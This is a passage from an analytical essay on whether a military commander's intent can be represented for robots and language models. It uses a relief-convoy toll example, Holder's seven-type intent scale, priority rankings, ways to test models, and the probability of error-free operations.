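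Filling in the table improves the order in some ways. The prose left out when the thirty days began and which day the first week was counted from, so the encoder had to choose. A staff that encoded its orders would probably find many such gaps before its subordinates did.

The fields also differ in how long they last. The permission to ride with the trucks expires after a week, but the purpose applies throughout. In a 2003 paper that Holder summarises, D.S. Neely proposed keeping a fairly static statement of intent for the whole operation separate from shorter-term intent, which commanders would post to a shared electronic display and update as events unfolded.

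The structured version has lost several things that a careful reader could find in the order and the briefing:

- **The meaning of "secure".** In the table it is a code, and software has its doctrinal sense only if somebody encodes that as well.
- **The firmness of each requirement.** The trucks "should" be reaching all five points by the end, which suggests that one bad day would not be a failure. The deadline on Friday may be much stricter, but both entries look the same.
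- **The reason for an answer.** The company commander could gather from the reply about the trucks that the agencies should decide how visible the soldiers are around them, and apply this to guards at a warehouse. The entry concerns only riding with trucks.
- **The link between purpose and result.** The order treats deliveries as a means of feeding people. The end state counts arrivals.

The last of these losses matters on the tenth day, when armed men demand a tenth of a truck's load. If the patrol hands it over, the truck reaches its distribution point, and a program that checks progress against the end state records a success. If the lieutenant refuses and holds the truck while she looks for an elder, the program records a missed delivery. The program therefore rates handing over the goods above refusing, although refusing is the better decision.

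Software also needs a default rule for actions that no field mentions. Forbidding them all would stop the patrol from speaking to the elders, while permitting them all would let it pay the toll. Human subordinates have no such rule and judge each unmentioned action by what they know about the commander, the army and the difference between talking to elders and paying a bribe.

The battalion commander could try to improve matters with the expressives field. Suppose he accurately describes his style by entering a low use of force, a high value for diplomacy and a low willingness to take risks. Paying the toll suits this style better than refusing, because it involves no force, keeps relations with the armed men friendly and exposes nobody to danger. A high value for ethics would not settle the matter, because the entry does not specify that giving relief food to armed men is unethical.

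Other parts of the commander's intent were never in the order, such as the wish to hear of trouble early, so encoding the order does not lose them. A lieutenant would know them whether reading the order as prose or as a table, but a program has them only if another source provides them.

Commanders would also need a convenient way to enter such information. Brian Donnelly and Scott Galster discuss the design of interfaces for capturing intent in a chapter of Stouffer and Farley's book. Holder reports that Gary Klein collected 97 intent statements, which ranged from 21 to 484 words and often did not follow doctrine on content and structure. A form with compulsory fields would make such statements more uniform, and a field for outcomes to avoid might prompt commanders to include some of what they usually leave out. But commanders in a hurry may enter poor information just to complete the form.

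### Seven types of intent behaviour

In a 2017 report for the US Army Research Laboratory, which was studying how soldiers might give robots spoken instructions, Eric Holder asked what soldiers would expect of a machine that was supposed to understand their intent. From the literature and conversations with practitioners, he derived a scale of seven types of behaviour, ordered mainly by how much interpretation each needs and how much knowledge the instruction leaves unstated.

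| Type | Example | What the robot must already have |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic commands | Go to a waypoint and watch | A list of commands, a route and a map |
| 2. Ambiguous references | Go behind the parked car | A way to tell which car, and behind from whose point of view |
| 3. Performance conditions | Go there undetected | Knowledge of how terrain and lines of sight affect who can see it |
| 4. Determining the task | Search an area for threats | Knowledge of what counts as a threat there, where to look and how sure to be |
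| 5. Adapting the assignment | Break off to help a casualty | An order of priority, and knowledge of the mission's phases and end state |
| 6. Several people | Handle conflicting requests from a team | Knowledge of each person's role and whose request comes first |
| 7. No consistent human input | Work alone towards an end state | A way to weigh the risks and rewards of possible actions |

Holder thought that only types 4 and above really tested intent. Up to type 3, the robot receives an exact task and has some freedom only in how to carry it out, while from type 4 it has to work out what the task is. Shattuck's situation reports, which made the company commanders' original task impossible or unnecessary, correspond to type 5, as does the toll on the airfield road. Type 7 is closest to mission command, because the robot receives a role or an end state and chooses among possible tasks.

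The scale shows how much knowledge lies behind a short instruction. To follow "Go there undetected", the robot needs some idea of who might be looking, from where, and what they could see through. Holder's list of requirements for each type is also more specific about unstated knowledge than most discussions of implicit intent. To search an area for threats, for instance, a robot needs to know how long to spend on each building and whether 70 or 90 per cent certainty is enough before it moves on.

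The order of the types is less convincing because several things vary along the scale. Type 6 depends on how many people the robot deals with, and type 7 on how long it can work without them. Holder calls type 6 a different thread and warns that some later types may prove simpler in practice than earlier ones. A machine that monitors one empty road for a month needs little human input but may be unable to tell which parked car a soldier means. Holder still assumes that the knowledge needed for each type builds on the types before it.

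He presented the framework as a starting point for discussion and had not tested it on robots. Its judgements about difficulty date from 2017, when developers usually gave robots background knowledge by programming them or training them for a narrow purpose.

### Rules, priorities and experience

Holder thought that robots would not need, or be able to use, much implicit knowledge in the near term. It was reasonable at the time to think they could not use it, but the claim that they would not need it is hard to reconcile with his own scale, in which every type from 2 upwards depends on something that the instruction leaves out. He resolved this tension by proposing that people write the necessary knowledge down as rules, so that more explicit intent would make up for the missing implicit intent. He added that preparing the robot must not take so much work that the robot is no longer worth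 having.

Holder's two examples are to minimise harm to humans and always to give priority to helping casualties. These can conflict, because a rescue under fire may cause more harm than it prevents. Elsewhere he reports from discussions with soldiers that they readily understood priorities such as keeping contact with the enemy over rescuing a comrade, when the rescue could endanger more soldiers and the mission. That contradicts his rule of always putting casualties first. Someone could add an exception to the rule, but the exception might need exceptions of its own, which is the difficulty Pigeau and McCann saw in telling subordinates what not to do.

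A ranking of priorities may be a more efficient way to express intent than a list of rules. Holder cites a simulated law enforcement task in which Winner and colleagues gave some participants an intent that prescribed particular courses of action, and gave others an intent with priorities for choosing among courses of action, such as risk and cost. The priorities led to better shared interpretation and adaptation. This is the most direct experimental evidence on what an encoding of intent should contain, although the participants were people, who could work out for themselves what "risk" meant.

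In the relief area, the battalion commander might rank his priorities like this:

1. Avoid casualties among civilians.
2. Keep relief supplies out of the hands of armed groups.
3. Deliver to every point every day.
4. Hand the work over to the agencies.

With this list, a program would prefer a late truck to one that had paid a toll. The four lines also settle many other cases that the original order leaves open. But the second line covers the toll only because the commander thought of armed groups. A program that followed the ranking strictly would also delay a truckload of medicine for a week to keep one bag of rice from a militiaman. Most commanders would give up the rice, and to express this the encoding would need weights as well as ranks.

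Holder also considers ways a machine could acquire knowledge that nobody has written down as rules. In one project, researchers paired an experienced intelligence analyst with software based on Controlled English, a restricted form of English that computers can process. They derived the software's vocabulary and rules of inference from the analyst's work with it. The method resembles how a junior officer learns from a senior one, except that it produces rules that other people can read and correct.

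Machines could also learn from repeated field exercises. Holder asks whether a robot that has learned from one team in one setting should apply the lessons to the next, or share them with robots that work with other teams. The lieutenant who learned on an earlier mission to pay tolls shows why this matters. Holder suggests focusing on what is implicit in the plan for a particular operation and setting aside the lifetime of experience that underlies common intent. He also distinguishes reading doctrine from living within it, and does not settle how much of that difference a document or database could make up.

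Because people misunderstand intent too, Holder wants people to be able to check the robot's understanding. He adapts methods that commanders already use, such as the backbrief, in which subordinates explain the plan in their own words. A machine that repeats an order word for word shows that it received the order, and one that paraphrases it shows a little more. Asking the machine about a new situation ("What will you do if the road is blocked?") tests its understanding further. The machine could also ask for clarification, but Holder notes that it would have to recognise that there was something to ask about. The lieutenant who paid the toll without hesitation would not have asked her commander about it even if her radio had worked.

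### Reading the order as written

Language models can process an order written in ordinary prose, which removes one reason for encoding intent in fields. In 2017 Holder imagined that a robot might one day receive orders and doctrine as electronic documents and extract what it needed, but only if it could tell what was relevant. Language models would also help planning software that compares many possible plans. Such software needs a measure of success, and staff have had to translate the commander's intent into that measure by hand.

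Hieb, Schade, Gustavsson and Holder did most of this work before such models were available, so their demonstrations and proposals provide no evidence about whether a model can supply a constraint the commander left unstated or infer priorities he never listed. These are separate abilities and would need different tests.

To test whether a model supplies missing constraints, researchers could give it the relief order and ask for a plan for the tenth day, when armed men stop the truck. Asking whether the patrol may hand over a tenth of the food as a toll would draw the model's attention to the toll, as a probe statement does with a staff officer. A model might reject the toll when asked about it but include it in its own plan. The plan is more relevant to an operation, where nobody would be there to ask about the toll.

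Researchers would also have to watch for response bias, because a model that refuses every action would avoid unacceptable ones, such as paying a toll, without understanding the commander's intent. A fair test would therefore include actions that the order does not mention but the commander would accept, such as speaking to the elders, and score the answers with d′.

Inferring priorities is harder to test, because a model may have the right values in general and still be wrong about a particular commander. Suppose two battalion commanders issue the same written order. One would hold the truck rather than pay, while the other knows the town has a day's food left and would pay once, under protest, and report it. A model that receives only the order and always gives the same answer will be wrong about one of them, however sensible the answer is.

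To do better, a model needs evidence about each commander, such as his past decisions. In a simplified case with four priorities, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible rankings. A decision that puts the first priority above the second leaves 12. One that also puts the second above the third leaves 4, and one that puts the third above the fourth leaves a single ranking. Three well-chosen decisions would be enough if commanders were consistent and each decision involved only two priorities. Real decisions usually involve several at once, and a commander may change his mind, so a model would need many more examples and could only estimate the ranking.

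Researchers could measure the accuracy of such an estimate with a rank correlation between the model's ranking and the commander's own. They would again need strangers from the commander's army as a baseline, because a model that matched him no better than the strangers did would have inferred nothing about him in particular.

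## How much of intent a representation could capture

Software that receives an order, as fields or as prose, starts from what the commander wrote, and Pigeau and McCann hold that much of a commander's intent goes unwritten. Concluding from this that a machine-readable representation could hold only a small part of the intent takes several steps. Only some of those steps are theirs, and they do not draw the conclusion themselves. Their 2006 chapter is about people, and their 2002 remarks on machines concern who can command and who can accept responsibility.

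| Step | Who takes it |
|---|---|
| Commanders leave part of their intent unexpressed | Pigeau and McCann |
| Elaboration has to stop at some point | Pigeau and McCann |
| Unacceptable solutions greatly outnumber acceptable ones | Pigeau and McCann |
| Control mechanisms work poorly outside the conditions they were built for | Pigeau and McCann |
| Robots can use unstated knowledge only if people code it as rules | Holder, writing about the near term in 2017 |
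| An encoded order is a control mechanism | Implied by the 2002 definition of control, which does not mention encoded orders |
| A representation can therefore hold only a small part of intent | Neither Holder nor Pigeau and McCann |

Each of their four steps is plausible for commanders and subordinates, but that does not settle whether the step also limits what a machine could hold.

### Unsaid and unsayable

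Implicit intent is what the commander leaves unsaid, so by definition a representation of what the commander said contains none of it. But an unstated expectation, such as that the company should speak to the elders before searching a house, becomes explicit once somebody writes it down. The definition does not limit how many expectations a staff could make explicit in this way.

If some unstated expectations could not be put into words, that would limit how much of intent a representation could capture. Bryant and colleagues, in Stouffer and Farley's book, write that speakers rely on listeners to supply knowledge that would be "difficult or impossible to convey explicitly". The experienced sergeant's judgement of the men at the barrier is probably knowledge of this kind.

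Other unspoken expectations are simple. Holder cites Spiker and colleagues, who argue that rules of the form "if X then Y" let Army teams work without talking. Each member knows what to do when X happens, and the others know what he will do. Anyone could write such a rule down beforehand.

How much intent is left unwritten depends on which documents one counts. The rules of engagement, for example, are not in the relief order, but a force could give them to software along with the order and the doctrine manuals. The definitional argument therefore applies much better to a single order than to everything a force could give a machine.

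### The cost of saying more

Pigeau and McCann write that elaboration and clarification must at some point "give way to action". Jamie Freestone gives a general reason for this in *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper published by the Australian Army. He argues that sending any message takes time and energy, even for animals or single cells.

Elaborating an order for people takes their time as well as the commander's. A lieutenant could not learn a 3,000-line annex overnight, but software could load it in seconds. A force could also reuse much of the text. If writing and checking one expectation takes ten minutes, a staff with six hours before an operation could add 36. A force that spent 500 hours once could write 3,000 and give them to every headquarters.

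This would work only for expectations that many operations share. In those six hours, the battalion commander would still have to write down his opinion of the town's elders and his estimate of how long its food will last. The lines would also need interpreting, as the line about tolls did. With machines, it makes sense for commanders to elaborate much further than they do now, but at some point they still have to stop and rely on the reader.

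### Prohibitions and principles

A text can exclude solutions without listing them, as a speed limit rules out every higher speed in one line. So a commander's inability to list every unacceptable solution does not by itself mean that a representation can capture little of intent. How much it can capture depends on whether the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable solutions has a short description that the reader can apply.

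A speed limit is a short rule that drivers can apply because they have speedometers. "Do not let armed groups profit from the relief" is just as short and rules out many plans, but the reader has to decide whether hiring a militiaman's cousin as a driver breaks it. A programmer could define "profit" as a list of payments and relationships, but the list would omit whatever the programmer had not thought of. The argument about prohibitions therefore shows that a short wording depends on a capable reader, not that a representation must be incomplete in its wording.

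Freestone's main claim is that this dependence is the crucial bottleneck for the development, safety and reliability of language models and of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks. Engineers designed programming languages for instructing computers, whereas natural language evolved among early humans for other purposes. If Freestone is right, giving a machine the order in prose preserves more of the commander's meaning but makes it less certain which meaning the machine will act on. The claim does not help advocates of encoded fields much, because someone must still decide in advance what counts as profit, even in a more precise language.

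### Beyond the conditions foreseen

An encoded order is brittle in the same way as the other control mechanisms Pigeau and McCann describe, because it contains only the categories its designers expected to need. As one way to cope with this, Holder mentions restricting a robot's vocabulary and rules of inference to the situations it is likely to meet. This makes the encoding manageable, but it leaves out unexpected situations, which are the ones commanders write intent statements for.

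Learned models weaken this argument. A language model's training text probably includes doctrine, the laws of war, memoirs and much ordinary writing about feeding the hungry, so the model may have learned norms that nobody encoded. It could then identify a toll on relief food as wrong without a rule about tolls. Holder observed in 2017 that machine-learning researchers, having accepted that nobody could program every eventuality in advance, were developing techniques to let robots adapt.

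Few benchmarks systematically assess language models' military decisions, according to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests whether models avoid the worst norm-violating decisions in a simulated military crisis. The test is useful for checking whether a model has very general norms, but a model could pass it and still be wrong about what a particular army or commander would accept.

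The breadth of the training text also causes errors. The text probably includes accounts of convoys that paid tolls and got through, and manuals from armies that use "secure" in different senses. The model therefore has to apply the right norm to the case as well as contain it, much as the lieutenant who had served on a mission with tolls had to realise that this commander would think differently.

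### Five kinds of intent

These arguments lead to different answers for different parts of a commander's intent, so a single percentage would mean little. A percentage cannot be read off the intent pyramid either, because its areas are not measurements. Even if the pyramid were read literally, the figure would depend on whether it was taken as flat or solid. An explicit tip taking up the top quarter of the height would be about 6 per cent of a flat triangle's area but less than 2 per cent of a solid pyramid's volume.

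It is useful to ask what a staff would have to do to represent each part of intent. Pigeau and McCann's layers classify expectations by where a person learned them. The kinds below are not theirs, and they classify intent by how hard it is to represent.

| Kind of intent | Example from the relief operation | What a representation could hold |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | Trucks should reach all five points every day by day 30 | Nearly all of it, if the original wording is kept |
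| Statable but unstated | Speak to the elders before searching a house | Whatever somebody thinks to ask about and record |
| Open-ended norms | Relief is for those who need it | The words, but not every application |
| Specific to one commander and unit | How long he would delay medicine to avoid paying a toll | An estimate, if there is evidence of his past decisions |
| Commitment | Carrying on when the road is blocked | A description of it, and instructions about effort |

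Stated intent is the easiest to represent, though the encoded relief order lost some of it, such as how firm each requirement was. A system that keeps the order's original text beside the fields can avoid most of these losses. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper that applies mission command to uncrewed systems, describes mission orders as well suited to machines because they give objectives and constraints without prescribing a method. Its example is a theoretical scenario with an autonomous ground vehicle, and it acknowledges that a real mission would need the tasks, constraints and commander's intent encoded in a form the machine can act on.

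People leave some intent unstated even though they could state it. How much of it a representation captures depends on their effort and foresight. Staff can ask the commander "what if" questions, record the answers, and reuse them in other situations where they apply. Software could also propose questions. But nobody can tell from the record how many expectations are still missing, so a staff with 200 answers cannot know whether it has half of what matters.

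Open-ended norms are harder because recording the words is not enough to apply them. "Relief is for those who need it" is easy to write down, but a reader who applies it to a new case must remember relevant facts, compare the case with others and draw an inference. Pigeau and McCann list all of these among the skills needed to interpret intent. The skills belong to the human subordinate, or in a machine to the model or reasoning software, rather than to the representation. A poor result on such norms might therefore be a failure of the reader even if the representation was as complete as anyone could make it.

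The difficulty also grows with the machine's authority. Holder did not expect robots to be authorized to use lethal force on their own in the near term. He thought that if they were, they would need much broader rules and reasoning to decide which target had priority, whether to capture or kill, what collateral damage to accept, and how the civilian population would react. The results are less serious if a program that only schedules trucks misinterprets a norm.

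Expectations specific to one commander and unit have the opposite problem. Many of them are simple, such as a preference for hearing bad news early, but there is little evidence of them. A model may have thousands of pages on military ethics to learn from but only a dozen of this commander's decisions. Some of those decisions will reflect his superior's wishes or a shortage of vehicles instead of his own priorities. An estimate of his priorities also becomes less useful when he leaves, because his successor may rank them differently. A unit's habits may outlast its commander, but a representation can include them only if someone has observed and recorded them.

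*Meaningful Human Command* accepts that a machine cannot reach a subjective human understanding of the mission, but argues that it can develop a functional model of the objectives, constraints and commander's intent. This seems the right standard for the first four kinds of intent, since the commander needs a suitable decision from the machine, whether or not it experiences understanding as a human subordinate would. But calling a model functional does not show that it works well. Evidence of that would have to come from testing it on decisions like those Shattuck gave his company commanders.

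### Whether commitment is information

A commander can inform subordinates fully without making them care about the mission, which is why Pigeau and McCann count commitment as a separate factor. Similarly, their 2002 article holds that superiors can write down everything for which a subordinate is accountable, but what they call extrinsic responsibility is missing until the subordinate accepts the list. Adding a statement of acceptance to the list would not mean that the subordinate had accepted it.

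A representation can contain information about commitment. For example, a note that one company is exhausted and resentful might help a commander decide which company gets the harder task. But the note describes the company's commitment and is not itself a form of commitment.

An opening quotation in *Redefining Command and Control* shows what commitment adds. It describes peacekeepers in Bosnia bringing food to elderly people cut off by snow. When the vehicles could go no further, the soldiers filled their rucksacks and ran up the roads. If they had turned back with the vehicles, they could probably have reported truthfully that the roads were impassable.

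Some of what commitment achieved here could be written as an instruction. A commander could tell a machine to try other means if vehicles cannot get through, and state how much time and risk a delivery is worth. Ordinary planning software would not withhold effort out of resentment, as a platoon might. Its persistence depends on how its designers and users set its objective, which a representation could record. So the theory's commitment factor may matter less for a machine than for a soldier, or may become partly a question of how well people specified the task.

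The instruction still does not cover everything Pigeau and McCann mean by will, which includes making one's own decision and being determined to act on it despite opposition. They also write of a self-generated obligation to the mission. Improving the format of orders would not settle whether any machine could have such an obligation, because that is a question about minds.

In another of the chapter's opening quotations, General E.L.M. Burns, who commanded a Canadian corps in Italy, explains why he gave his divisional commanders so much freedom. He thought they would carry out a plan they had made and believed in with more vigour than a possibly better one imposed from above. If he was right, a very full representation of the commander's wishes could leave human subordinates better informed but less committed. A force that encoded its orders for machines might therefore be wise to give its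 officers less detail.

### What "only humans command" adds

Pigeau and McCann's assumption that only humans command is true by definition, so it does not settle how far a machine could grasp intent. If a program on the airfield road refuses the toll, holds the truck and sends for an elder, it has not commanded under their definition, but it has done what the commander wanted. The assumption does not limit how many such decisions a program could get right.

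The distinction between controlling and commanding in Pigeau and McCann's 2002 article helps describe what the program is doing. A program that switches to a foot delivery because its instructions list that option is clearly controlling. A program that devises an unlisted option does something that would count as command if a soldier did it, and the definition of command excludes it only because the program is not human.

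The article also mentions that algorithms do not set their own initial conditions. On this view, a commander who puts an intent into a machine commands by creating the representation and deciding when the machine may act on it. This shifts the problem from what the machine understands to what the commander authorises. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, a chapter with the same main title as the 2026 paper, considers whether people can authorise an autonomous system's later actions through a contract made beforehand, and so keep moral and legal responsibility for operations that run much faster or slower than human decisions. *Synthesized Command & Control* proposes a related framework that embeds the commander's intent, operational constraints and governance rules in AI systems. It is meant to preserve human authority continuously, without relying on a person to intervene from time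 to time.

Both proposals are consistent with "only humans command", since a human sets the terms, but they depend on how well those terms cover what happens. If the contract requires supplies to reach the distribution points, and the machine pays a toll to get them there, the commander has authorised the deliveries and must now decide whether he also authorised the payment. He could answer for it, as commanders answer for their subordinates, but he would be accepting responsibility for a choice he neither made nor foresaw. Pigeau and McCann call this ineffectual command.

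The assumption matters here mainly as a reason to leave some decisions with people even if a machine would usually decide them correctly, because someone has to be able to answer for them. It gives no reason to think that the machine would decide them badly.

### When every decision has to be right

Suppose that an operation involves 40 decisions, of which 24 follow from the order as written and 16 need unstated intent. Software gets the 24 right every time, and judges each of the 16 correctly with probability *p*. If its judgements are independent, the probability of getting all 40 right is

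*p*¹⁶.

With *p* at 0.9, this is about 19 per cent. With *p* at 0.99, it is about 85 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, the software would have to judge each decision correctly about 99.7 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show that a representation could cover most of a commander's unstated intent and still leave a flawless operation unlikely.

The assumption of independence is probably wrong. A model is likely to get every roadblock right or every one wrong, depending on whether it correctly represents how the commander feels about tolls. The table compares independent judgements with two other cases. In one, the 16 decisions form four groups of four, and the model gets each group either entirely right or entirely wrong. In the other, all 16 depend on a single point.

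| Chance that any one judgement is right | All 16 independent | Four groups of four | All 16 depend on one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19% | 66% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 85% | 96% | 99% |

The average number of mistakes is the same within each row, 1.6 in the upper row and 0.16 in the lower. When its judgements are related, the software is more likely to get through an operation without a mistake, but when it fails, it fails several times.

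A machine that can tell which decisions are doubtful could do better by referring them to a person. Suppose the software has a 0.99 probability of judging each of 12 of the 16 decisions correctly, but only 0.63 for each of the other four. Its average is still 0.9, and if the judgements are independent it gets all 16 right about 14 per cent of the time. If it passes the four hard ones to an officer who answers them correctly, the figure rises to about 89 per cent. This depends on the software recognising the hard cases and on the radio working, and the lieutenant on the airfield road had no radio contact when she needed it.

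People do not get everything right either. Shattuck's battalion commanders accepted 17 of their company commanders' 32 responses. An officer who succeeded at that rate, independently each time, would get 16 in a row right about once in 25,000 operations. Shattuck chose difficult situations, so these figures exaggerate how often officers go wrong. Armies can still function when subordinates sometimes misread intent, because superiors notice and correct many of the mistakes. A perfect record matters most where a single mistake cannot be undone, as when a patrol fires on a crowd.

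Copies of the same software also make the same mistakes. If 50 lieutenants each have a one in ten chance of paying a toll, about five will pay. If 50 patrols follow identical software that has a one in ten chance of being wrong about tolls, usually none will pay, but one time in ten all 50 will. Like Pigeau and McCann's unit of clones, these patrols would act alike even when wrong. Five payments on different roads would look like lapses that the battalion commander could correct the next day, but 50 on the same morning would look like a policy, and the armed groups would expect to be paid again.
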